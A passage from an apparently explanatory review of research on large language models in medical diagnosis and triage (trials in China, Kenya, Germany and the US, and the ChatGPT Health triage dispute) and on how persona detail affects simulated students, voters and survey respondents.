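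A much larger Chinese trial used newer models. ClinicalTrials.Veeva and AI Analytics both reproduce its registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. The trial ran from April to July 2025 with 6,360 adults and 48 written cases. Participants first answered without help, then consulted either a DeepSeek model (V3 or R1) or a search engine and answered again. The researchers also gave the cases to four models alone and to 33 doctors. Recording each person's answers before and after improves on the Oxford design because it would show how often people abandon a correct answer after consulting a model.

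No results seem to be public yet. When they appear, one exclusion rule will be worth checking. The researchers dropped people who finished in under three minutes in the search group, but under six in the DeepSeek group. Using a chatbot takes longer, but if hasty people give worse answers, the rule would remove more of them from the DeepSeek group and make DeepSeek look better.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tried a system called AMIE with 100 real patients at a Boston primary care practice in 2025, up to five days before their urgent-care appointments. AMIE runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, with no extra medical training, and its prompts make it lead the conversation. Before suggesting anything, it asks about symptoms, tracks what information is still missing, and summarises the case for the patient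 to correct.

In 90% of cases, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the one in the patient's record eight weeks later. The closest Oxford figure is the 66% to 73% of conversations in which a relevant condition came up, since both figures measure what the system mentioned, not what the patient concluded. The comparison is rough because the cases and scoring were different, but it suggests that a system that asks the questions can avoid many failures to mention a relevant condition.

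The 90% figure may be somewhat high. The patients' doctors received AMIE's list before the appointment, so it could have influenced the diagnosis they recorded. The patients were also easier than average to help, because they all had English as their main language, a single complaint and a computer to type on, and clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies. Another doctor watched every chat and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards. A hospital that put AMIE on its website without these arrangements would be using it in a new setting.

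### Fitting a tool to Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who study for three years and then do a year of supervised internship. In February 2024 Penda gave its clinicians a button they could press to get a language model's feedback on a visit. They used it in only about 60% of visits, and often ignored correct advice.

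*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda rebuilt this tool, called AI Consult. The new version runs in the background. Whenever a clinical officer finishes a part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, it sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, which returns a colour and a reason. Green means no concerns, and yellow means there is advice that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before going on, though the decision remains theirs.

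Penda fitted the tool to its clinics through the prompt and the software, without retraining the model. The prompt included a summary of clinical guidelines, information about Penda, and examples of what deserved each colour. Staff then changed several things after watching clinicians use it:

- They made missing vital signs, such as temperature, a red alert, but relaxed the standard for a patient's history because it set off too many warnings.
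- They stopped the tool from asking for tests that Penda's clinics don't have.
- They moved the alerts earlier. In the first design, an alert came as the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, when the officer had already explained the plan and found it awkward to change.
- They cut the average response time to under three seconds, after finding that slow replies arrived too late to be useful.

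As with GPT Tutor's prompt, a clinic in another country would have to rewrite the local details.

### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda and OpenAI studied the new version at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Half of the clinical officers at each clinic, chosen at random, could see its advice. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 of nearly 40,000 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The reductions below cover the main period, from March. The error rates are approximate, calculated from the reductions and the published number of visits needed to prevent one error.

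| Type of error | Reduction (95% confidence interval) | Rate without the tool | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 28% | 19% |
| Tests ordered | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 57% | 49% |

The tool helped with every type of error, but about half of the visits still had a treatment error. These rates depend heavily on who rated the visits. When two doctors rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly about whether it contained an error, with kappas of 0.22 to 0.29.

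A more serious problem is that the panel saw only the notes. An officer who gets warnings about missing details will write fuller notes, which can look like better care even if the patient's treatment is the same. The biggest reduction was in history-taking, where this effect is most likely. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, used a more direct method at two Nigerian clinics, where doctors on site assessed the same patients and laboratory tests checked for common conditions.

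The improvement at Penda also depended on persuading officers to use the tool. During the first month, officers with AI Consult left a red warning unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as in the control group, where the software recorded warnings without showing them. Treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which wasn't statistically significant. Penda then sped up the tool's replies, appointed a keen user in each clinic to coach colleagues, and told officers how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell to 20% in the AI Consult group, while the control group's share stayed at 40%.

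Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group and 4.3% in the control group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

### Patients in the randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues started a more independent trial in April 2025, four days after that study ended, and report it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the research.

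The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to hospital or emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of treatment failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the difference was not statistically significant.

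The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, accounted for 23% of patients in the AI Consult group and 9% in the control group. If patients at the clinics with more AI Consult visits were more likely to have a treatment failure anyway, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. A change in the mix of cases can alter a model's average score in the same way.

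The adjusted estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is quite possible. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. To detect modest changes in hospital admissions and deaths, they would have needed more than 100,000 patients.

Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits and rated those written with AI Consult more highly. The odds of an appropriate treatment plan, for example, were 1.71 times as high. Patient outcomes hardly changed, but about 98% of patients had no treatment failure with or without the tool, so many of the errors it prevented probably wouldn't have affected recovery within two weeks.

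The same doctors examined 1,000 red alerts. They judged 91.8% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these visits, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The doctors considered the officers' decision justified only 28.4% of the time. As in Oxford, much of the model's good advice went unused, even though these users had medical training.

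Officers in this trial received no incentives for following the advice, unlike in Penda's earlier study. The trial is therefore a better guide to ordinary use, but the lack of incentives may have reduced the benefit. Some officers in the control group might also have learned from the tool during the earlier study, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

Individual patients may still have benefited. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinician named Njeri says AI Consult helped her spot a child's condition she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the condition, and the child may need surgery. Serious cases like this are rare in primary care, so even a trial of nearly 10,000 patients can't measure how often the tool catches them.

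### Medical students and rheumatology

The best result for a human and a model working together came from Marburg in Germany. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) gave 68 students three written cases of joint and immune diseases. Half could use Google, medical websites and books. The other half first answered with the same resources and then also used GPT-4o.

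Students with GPT-4o put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the control group and 71.6% for GPT-4o alone. The benefit varied widely between cases. The lupus figures below are derived from the figures for the other cases and the overall averages.

| Correct diagnosis | Control group | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare disease of the blood vessels | 0% | 85.3% |
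| Rheumatoid arthritis | 55.9% | 52.9% |
| Systemic lupus erythematosus | 41% | 94% |

GPT-4o made students worse at diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis, and the table doesn't show most of the harm. Before consulting it, 73.5% of the students in the GPT-4o group had the right answer. GPT-4o usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which begins in childhood, although the patient was 20 and had been ill for only four months. The share of students who chose this wrong diagnosis rose from 2.9% (one of 34) to 38.2%. Two students asked GPT-4o about the age limit for the juvenile disease and kept their correct answer.

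A trial that compared the two groups only at the end would have found a difference of three percentage points on this case and missed a fall of more than 20 points. Three cases from one university also can't show how often GPT-4o misleads students, because a set with more cases like this one could have produced a much smaller benefit.

### Training, design or task

It would be easy to conclude that trained people can use these models and the public can't. But the settings differed in more than the users' training:

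| | Oxford | Marburg | Nairobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | General public | Medical students | Clinical officers |
| What the model received | The user's own account of the case | The whole case, with a standard prompt | The officer's notes |
| What it returned | An ordinary chat reply | Five diagnoses with likelihoods and reasons | A colour, a reason and a suggested action |
| Task | Name conditions and choose a service | Name the diagnosis | Catch errors in real visits |

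The information the model received probably explains much of the difference in results. In Marburg, study staff made students enter the standard prompt and the complete case, and asked them to try again if they left something out. This prevented the incomplete descriptions that caused the first loss in the Oxford trial, regardless of how much the students knew about medicine. Roemer and colleagues also think the prompt and the complete information contributed to their better results.

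Training may explain more of what happened next. The Marburg students included the right diagnosis among their top five in 91.2% of cases, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4o alone, so they were adding knowledge of their own. You also need to know that juvenile arthritis has an age limit before you can think to ask about it. But the ranked list of diagnoses could also have helped, and the trial can't separate its effect from that of training.

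Training isn't enough to ensure that people use a model's advice well. More than a third of the Marburg students ended up with a wrong diagnosis that almost none of them had considered before, and most of the Kenyan officers didn't fully follow good advice. The students trusted the model too much and the officers too little, so telling all users to trust it more, or less, would help one group and make the other's mistake worse.

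The clearest evidence that design and support affect results comes from Penda's first study. The share of visits with an unresolved warning halved after Penda sped up the replies and began coaching, even though the officers and the model stayed the same. The control group's rate hardly changed, so a change in patients or season is unlikely to explain the drop. Penda introduced the faster replies and the coaching close together, so a clinic that adopted only one of them might see a smaller improvement.

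How much a model can help also depends on the task. None of the Marburg control group recognised the rare vascular disease, so GPT-4o could help a lot. The Oxford cases were mostly common conditions that people can look up on a health website, and Bean and colleagues warn that results might differ for rarer ones. In Nairobi, nearly all patients avoided treatment failure even without the tool.

A trial could separate the effects of training and design by giving the same cases to students and to the public, and randomly assigning half of each group to an ordinary chat and half to the Marburg procedure. Even if the public did well with that procedure, it would be hard to use in real life. People who feel ill have no written case to paste into a chatbot, so the tool has to get the information from them through questions.

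A trial in Lahore, Pakistan, is testing whether the design of an AI tool affects how well people without medical training use it. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* lists 220 participants and a completion date of July 2027. All participants can use GPT-4o and the web. For one group, a fixed prompt makes GPT-4o ask about the patient's history before it suggests anything, then list the possible conditions, their likelihoods and the recommended service in a standard format. If this group does better, the trial will show that the design helped, but not whether the questions or the format helped more, because the same group gets both.

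## Health triage tested with written cases and with patients' own wording

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. A nurse in an emergency department can look at patients and question them, but a chatbot has only what people type, which was often incomplete in the Oxford trial.

Most tests of AI triage give the model a case written by a clinician. These cases contain more information than a patient's message, including the person's history and often blood pressure and laboratory results. They are also less realistic, because the clinician knows the diagnosis and has already picked out the facts that matter, while a patient might just type "sick all night, think it was the prawns".

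The amount of detail in a test case and the realism of its wording can vary separately. A researcher can put a complete case into everyday language, or cut most of the facts and keep the medical terms. Several studies from 2026 changed one or the other, and a dispute about one of them shows that the form of the answer also affects the results.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, a team led from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, began testing it. Their paper, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), describes 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version had only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers also varied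 the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. This made 16 variants of each of the 60 cases, or 960 answers.

Every message told ChatGPT Health to use only the information supplied and to reply with a short explanation, a confidence score and one letter:

- **A:** monitor at home
- **B:** see a doctor in the next few weeks
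- **C:** see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- **D:** go to the emergency department now

It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. Three doctors had set the correct level for each case from clinical guidelines. For half of the cases they accepted either of two neighbouring letters. These are the results for the other half:

| Correct level | Answers | Correct | Too low | Too high |
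|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The 51.6% made headlines. It means that ChatGPT Health told 33 of 64 emergency patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

Those 64 answers covered only two illnesses. ChatGPT Health rated the urgency of an asthma attack too low in 28 of 32 answers, but made the same mistake in 5 of 32 answers about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 of those answers right. Across all six illnesses, it rated the urgency too low in 33 of 192 answers, or 17%.

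The 52% and 17% figures both depend on how many of the cases resemble the asthma attack, so neither is the error rate for emergencies in general. Ramaswamy and colleagues think ChatGPT Health recognises textbook emergencies but does less well when the danger depends on how an illness will develop. That may be right, but the evidence comes mostly from one asthma case.

As a reviewer pointed out in the published peer review file, the 16 variants mostly left the answer unchanged, so the study provides much less evidence than 960 separate tests would. Reassurance from friends or family did have an effect in the cases with two acceptable triage levels. The answer differed from the baseline in 13.3% of messages that included reassurance and 3.3% of those that didn't. Just over half of all these changes were towards less urgent care.

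The confidence scores were little help in spotting mistakes, averaging 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbots also expressed high confidence in all 23 emergencies they rated too low.

### An objection to the format

Before publication, one reviewer objected that the prompts didn't resemble what a real patient would write, and suggested letting the model answer freely and then matching its advice to the four levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the fixed format because it made answers easy to compare, but listed it as a limitation. They also argued that complete, tidy cases were the most favourable conditions for a model, so the real error rate was probably higher than 51.6%.

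An OpenAI spokesperson disagreed, saying the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, according to Pulse, a British publication for health professionals.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection directly in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The first version appeared in March and the latest in October. They used ordinary models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, not ChatGPT Health itself.

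In their first study, the researchers gave five models 17 new scenarios, which language models had written under a doctor's direction. The models chose the correct triage level 63.6% of the time under restrictions like those in the original test, and 70.1% of the time with patient-style messages and no restrictions. The researchers removed the answer format and the other instructions together, so this comparison can't show which restriction mattered.

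A smaller experiment on an asthma case changed one thing at a time. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended it in all 25 runs. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. In a related check on four of the models, adding the original test's other restrictions one by one made little difference.

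The March version of the paper drew a strong conclusion from this first study. Its title blamed the evaluation format and "not model capability".

### The second study points the other way

For the October version, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the 60 original cases through six models. They used the original wording or a patient-style rewrite with the same facts, and asked for either a letter or a free-text answer. Two other language models converted the free-text answers into letters.

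| Wording | Answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Too low, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time, patient-style messages with free-text answers had the lowest score, and requiring the model to answer with a letter raised it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say their results don't support the earlier idea that natural interaction "rescues" triage. The October title now includes the words "not only model capability".

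The free-text answers explain much of the 50%. Whenever a judging model rated an emergency too low, it gave the answer a C, although the advice was to get care the same day. For the ketoacidosis case without measurements, the typical advice was to check blood sugar and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges scored this as C because the four-level scale has nothing between C ("within 24 to 48 hours") and D ("now"). When the same message required a single letter, the models chose D in all 12 runs.

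These results don't show whether the models' advice changed or only its score, because the models wrote a new answer for each format. The free-text advice is also not necessarily as safe as answer D, since it depends on the patient reading to the end, having a meter and acting on the result. About 60% of all free-text answers made urgent care depend on information the model didn't have, and 37% asked the patient a question, but the test ended before the patient could reply.

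### What the dispute leaves open

The second study doesn't show that the original result was wrong about ChatGPT Health. The researchers' log lists the model behind the product as GPT-5 mini, which is smaller than most of the models in the reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested only the basic version of each case. On those versions, ChatGPT Health had rated one of the four emergencies too low, compared with 17% for the six models, but one answer per case is too few for a useful comparison.

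Doctors may also disagree about the correct answers. Most of the original errors concerned a patient with asthma who could still speak in full sentences after using an inhaler four times. The doctor who checked answers for the reply didn't think this patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. That doctor was one of the paper's authors and reviewed a small sample chosen to include difficult cases. The disagreement is therefore a reason to get more opinions on the case, but not to discard the original label.

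Ramaswamy and colleagues don't appear to have published a response to the reply. Their answer to the reviewer comes closest, and the prediction they made in it about real patients is still largely untested. The rewrites changed the wording but kept every fact. In one, a patient with ketoacidosis lists his blood pressure, breathing rate, bicarbonate and "something called the anion gap", a list few people would type in full.

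Their own data also complicate the claim that incomplete messages would make triage worse. ChatGPT Health never underestimated the urgency of ketoacidosis when given only the symptoms, but did so in 5 of 16 answers when also given the measurements. Its explanations mentioned reassuring signs, such as normal potassium. In a case about suicidal thoughts, it linked to a crisis line in all 16 answers when the message had no laboratory results, and in none of the 16 when the message included normal ones. In another such case, the link appeared more often when results were included, so extra detail didn't have a consistent effect.

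The Mount Sinai team plans to test updated versions (*Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, 2026). Newer models still make some of these errors. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 rated 8% of high-risk breathing problems too low, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. These figures can't show how much models have improved since January, because the cases were different.

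### Back pain with and without the details

A Beijing study, *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), varied the amount of detail much more drastically. It tested the models on 160 real patients with low back pain, 20 for each of eight diagnoses. The models first received only the main complaint from the patient's record, then a 33-item questionnaire covering symptoms, medical history and a physical examination.

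In this study, "triage" meant deciding whether the pain came from the bones, joints or muscles and, if it didn't, naming the right department. It didn't include judging how urgent a case was. The models also had to name the diagnosis in the 120 musculoskeletal cases.

| | DeepSeek V3.2 | ChatGPT 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct triage, complaint only | 84.4% | 75.6% |
| Correct triage, questionnaire | 90.6% | 93.1% |
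| Correct diagnosis, complaint only | 48.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis, questionnaire | 76.7% | 87.5% |

Which model diagnosed better depended on how much information the researchers supplied. DeepSeek led by 13 points when given only the complaint, and ChatGPT led by 11 when given the questionnaire. A clinic that chose a model by its score on full records could pick the weaker one for patients who type a single sentence.

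The triage scores for the bare complaint are weak evidence of ChatGPT's skill. Six of the eight diagnoses were musculoskeletal, so a program that always answered "musculoskeletal" would have scored 75%, almost the same as ChatGPT.

This also helps to explain an odd result for cancer that had spread to the spine, which the study counted as musculoskeletal. Given only the complaint, DeepSeek put all 20 of these patients in the right category but named the cancer in only five. Given the questionnaire as well, it named the cancer in 11 but categorised only 16 correctly. Ma and colleagues suggest that the extra details pointed the models towards multiple myeloma, a blood cancer with similar symptoms that belonged to another department.

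Patients could not have filled every gap, whatever they said. Even with the questionnaire, the models correctly triaged only 55% to 60% of patients with myeloma, which doctors usually confirm with laboratory tests, scans and often a bone marrow sample.

The study shows how well the models performed when given better information, but not whether they would have obtained it themselves. They couldn't ask questions, and a patient at home couldn't have supplied the examination findings. Even the short complaints came from doctors' records, which surgeons translated into English, so they weren't in the patients' own words.

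### Before the patient can state the problem

In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens when a patient doesn't yet know which facts matter. They call the distance between a vague worry and a usable description of the problem the "preformulation gap". One of the researchers, Eyal Klang, also worked on the ChatGPT Health study.

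They wrote four cases that open with a short, misspelled message and reveal the danger later. In one, a patient blames vomiting on food poisoning. Two messages later, the patient mentions a "sugar problem" and a skipped injection, which together with the vomiting suggest ketoacidosis. The researchers ran each case once on three models, with and without a short added instruction. It told the model to:

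1. ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency before giving advice
2. say clearly whether anything the patient planned to do was unsafe
3. recommend the right level of care without sending everyone to hospital
4. write a summary the patient could read to a clinician

Without the instruction, 9 of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything, and with it none did. The instruction asked for a summary, and the models produced one in 10 of 12 conversations, up from none.

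These conversations followed a fixed script, so the patient revealed the diabetes whether or not the model asked. All three models then recognised the danger, with or without the instruction. Scoring only the final advice would not have shown whether a model had asked for this information.

For two of the cases, the researchers therefore used a simulated patient that answered only what it was asked. In one case, before a scripted message revealed the skipped insulin, diabetes had come up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. In the other, about calf soreness that might have been caused by a blood clot, the patient's long car journey came up in all six conversations.

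The instruction made the models ask questions first, but they didn't reliably ask the right one. According to Hua and colleagues' summary, the instruction suggested asking about age, location, severity, timing and danger signs. It didn't mention existing illnesses or medicines, which may be why the models didn't learn of the diabetes. Adding these to the list might help in this case, but another patient's diagnosis could depend on a recent operation or a trip abroad.

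Four cases with one run each can show that this failure happens, but not how often. Final advice was usually cautious in both conditions, so the study doesn't show that chatbots usually miss emergencies. Changes to the product may also change the problem. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) reports that OpenAI has added a place for users' medical records, and a model that has access to a prescription for insulin may not need to ask about diabetes.

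### Knowing the answer and asking the question

A case that includes all the relevant facts tests whether a model can use them correctly. Testing whether it seeks missing facts requires a sparse case, a format that allows follow-up questions, and someone to answer them. If the model has to answer at once, as with the bare back pain complaints, the test mostly measures its default assumptions when it has very little information.

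A model's score on complete cases can't substitute for its score on sparse ones, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the right advice depends on one fact that patients rarely mention. Model A gives the right advice 95% of the time when it has the fact, but asks for it in only 40% of conversations. Model B is right 88% of the time with the fact and asks for it in 80% of conversations. Without the fact, both are right 20% of the time.

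Model A: 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 20% = 50%

Model B: 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 20% = 74.4%

Model A would score 7 points higher than model B on a test with complete cases, but model B would give patients the right advice far more often.

A good score on sparse cases can also mislead, because a model can get every vague emergency right by sending everyone to hospital. ChatGPT Health showed some of this tendency. Among patients who could safely have stayed at home, it rated 34.4% of cases too urgent when given measurements and 95.3% when given only symptoms. A set of sparse cases therefore needs to include harmless ones, which Hua and colleagues' set did not.

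*ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* reports testing 16 ChatGPT models ten times on each of 45 cases. Taking the least urgent recommendation from several attempts raised overall accuracy by four percentage points. But this rule can never make advice more urgent, so any change it makes to the advice for an emergency makes that advice less safe, even if overall accuracy improves.

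## Simulated students and survey respondents: does more detail make them more realistic?

To test whether a chatbot asks good questions, developers need someone to answer them. Recruiting real pupils and patients takes time and money, and researchers must get their consent and protect their privacy. Many developers therefore use simulated users, as the Oxford researchers did when they had GPT-4o play the patients. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes four uses for simulated students: giving trainee teachers practice, giving pupils someone to teach, producing data, and trying out questions before real pupils see them. Other researchers use simulated people to answer surveys.

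A persona is the description that tells the model whom to play. It can be as short as an age and a home state, or as long as a life story. The evidence is mixed on whether a longer persona makes the simulated person more realistic, partly because "realistic" can mean two things.

### A convincing person and a realistic group

A simulated person is realistic if someone like that could exist and would plausibly behave that way. A simulated group is realistic if its answers are distributed like real people's. A group can fail this test even if each member is convincing. For example, a pupil who makes a sensible mistake and then understands the explanation is believable, but a real class of 30 is very unlikely to consist entirely of such pupils.

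Predicting each person's answer can conflict with reproducing the group's mix of answers. Suppose 100 people fit the same description, and 60 of them prefer design A while 40 prefer design B. A simulator that always gives the likelier answer gets 60 people right but shows everyone preferring A. A simulator that gives A for 60 people chosen at random and B for the rest matches the group's split exactly, but gets only about 52 people right (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40).

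A teacher practising a difficult conversation needs one convincing simulated pupil, while a company estimating how many customers will choose a given option needs a simulated group that is realistic as a whole. Testing a tutoring tool requires both, because the tool has to work for each pupil and its average results depend on the mix of pupils.

### Simulated elections

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, studied what happens to a group as its personas get longer. They used six open models, all now superseded, to generate about a million personas in four tiers:

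| Tier | Contents | Source of the added details |
|---|---|---|
| Census facts | Age, sex, race and state | US census data |
| Objective table | Also income, education, type of job and similar facts | The model, choosing from fixed categories |
| Subjective table | Also political views, leisure interests and similar traits | The model, in its own words |
| Narrative | A free description built on the census facts | The model |

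Researchers drew 1,000 sets of census facts for each US state, had language models expand them into fuller personas, and asked models to vote as each persona in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast the votes, the personas with only census facts came closest to the real 2024 result. The simulated vote moved left as the model wrote more of the description, and with narrative personas every state voted Democratic. The 2016 and 2020 simulations drifted similarly, although the models had probably seen those results in training.

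Every tier started from the same kind of census sample, so the drift must have come from the text the models added. Having one model write the personas and another vote did not remove the bias, and neither did prompting for neutrality.

The narrative personas were full of words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and rarely mentioned hardship. Li and colleagues think this cheerful tone skewed the answers, which is plausible, though they didn't test it by rewriting the personas. Personas can also skew answers more directly. When a model writes "Democrat" into a persona, that label largely determines the persona's vote.

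This kind of error is hard to spot by reading personas one at a time. For example, a model might describe 60 of 100 women in Ohio as volunteers at a community garden when the real number is 5. Each description is believable, but the simulated group will probably show more concern for the environment than real women in Ohio do.

Taking the details from real data isn't easy either, because public statistics often give the share of people with each trait but not with each combination. If half of adults are over 50 and half have a degree, the share with both traits could be anything from zero to 50%. A program that combines traits at random can produce profiles that almost no real person fits, such as someone who earns $500,000 a year but can't afford health insurance.

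### Scoring a simulated group

Li and colleagues scored each simulation as one minus the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real answers. This distance is the smallest amount of change that would turn one set of answers into the other: the share of answers that must move, multiplied by how far they move. With two possible answers, it is simply the difference between the two percentages. If 70% of simulated voters choose a candidate and 52% of real voters do, then:

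distance = |0.70 − 0.52| = 0.18

score = 1 − 0.18 = 0.82

A score of 0.82 is lower than the 0.98 that a program would get here by ignoring the personas and splitting every vote evenly. A simulation can also score 0.98 and predict the wrong winner, for example by giving a candidate 51% when the real figure is 49%. The score is therefore most useful for comparing simulations of the same question, as Li and colleagues did with their four tiers.

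They also asked the personas about everyday choices. As the models wrote more of the description, the personas increasingly preferred an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheap ordinary one, the humanities to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. The added text changed the answers, but there were no real answers to compare them with, so we can't tell whether it made them less accurate.

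### Two more tests of detail

In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (October 2025) reach almost the opposite conclusion. They had a DeepSeek model take a 120-question personality test as five personas, 300 times with the full version of each persona and 300 times with a shortened one. They then measured how well a computer could tell two personas apart by their test scores alone, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. For one pair, the result was 0.08 with the short versions and 0.92 with the full ones. The other four pairs were already above 0.95 with the short versions, so extra detail could hardly improve those results.

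This shows that detail can make simulated people differ more from each other, but not that it makes them resemble real people. Bai and colleagues tested the resemblance by comparing how personality scores change with age in simulated groups and in human surveys. They began with personas that the model had expanded from census data. They then told it to avoid an unrealistically positive slant, had it write like a novelist, and finally used fictional characters written by people. They report that the scores came closer to human ones as the personas became more detailed and realistic.

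The steps differed in more than detail. The second also added an instruction against positivity, and the last replaced the model's writing with text by human authors. Fictional characters also aren't a representative sample of any population, so a close match could partly be luck.

For *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) used 29 studies in which organisations had asked a total of 2,073 people to choose between designs, such as versions of an app screen, so they had real answers to every question. In their main method, one prompt described the whole audience and GPT-4.1 produced answers in batches of 20. The detailed version of this prompt included age, gender, education, personality and what participants had said about themselves in the original study. Where this information was missing, they used general statistics.

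The simulated and real answers differed significantly in 44% of the 78 tasks with the detailed description and in 46% with no description, so the added detail didn't help or do measurable harm.

Simulating one person at a time was much worse, with significant differences in 91% of tasks. These simulated people agreed with each other too often. On a scale where 0 means everyone chose the same design and 1 means an even split, real people averaged 0.86, the batches 0.93 and the individually simulated people 0.28. We would expect this from a simulator that usually gives the most likely answer for each person.

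GPT-5.2 picked the same favourite as real people in 65% of tasks, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4.1, but the researchers found no significant improvement. All three researchers are affiliated with UXtweak, the platform that hosted the original studies, so they have a commercial interest in tests with real people. The data are private, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis.

### Whose details, and details about what

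The three studies are easier to reconcile when set side by side:

| | Source of the details | What the researchers measured | Effect of more detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Language models | Votes and opinions | Further from real election results |
| Bai and colleagues | A language model, then human authors | Personality scores by age | Reportedly closer to human scores |
| Kuric and colleagues | Mostly real participants and population statistics | Choices between designs | No measurable change |

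The disagreement is probably due in part to who supplied the details. When a model invents details, it adds its own tendencies to the persona rather than information about a real person. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which extensive information from real people produced much closer simulations. But this can't be the whole explanation, because two of Bai and colleagues' intermediate steps also used model-written personas. Their instruction against a positive slant may have countered the cheerfulness Li and colleagues found.

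A detail also has to be related to the answer to help. Someone's party is a very good guide to their vote, so getting it wrong makes the simulated votes much less accurate. Their age and education may have almost nothing to do with which of two icons they prefer, which could be why accurate details didn't help Kuric and colleagues.

The choice of model can reverse the direction of the error. Li and colleagues tried one more model, Yi-34B, whose simulation of the 2020 election leaned strongly to the right. Bai and colleagues used only one model, so their result might not hold for others.

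None of the three studies compared true details with invented ones of the same length. A researcher could do this with people who have already completed a long questionnaire. One set of personas would contain their real answers and the other a model's guesses. Both sets would answer new questions that the real people had also answered. Until someone does this across several models, it is safer to treat each added detail as a possible source of bias than to assume it helps.

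### Teachers' views of simulated pupils

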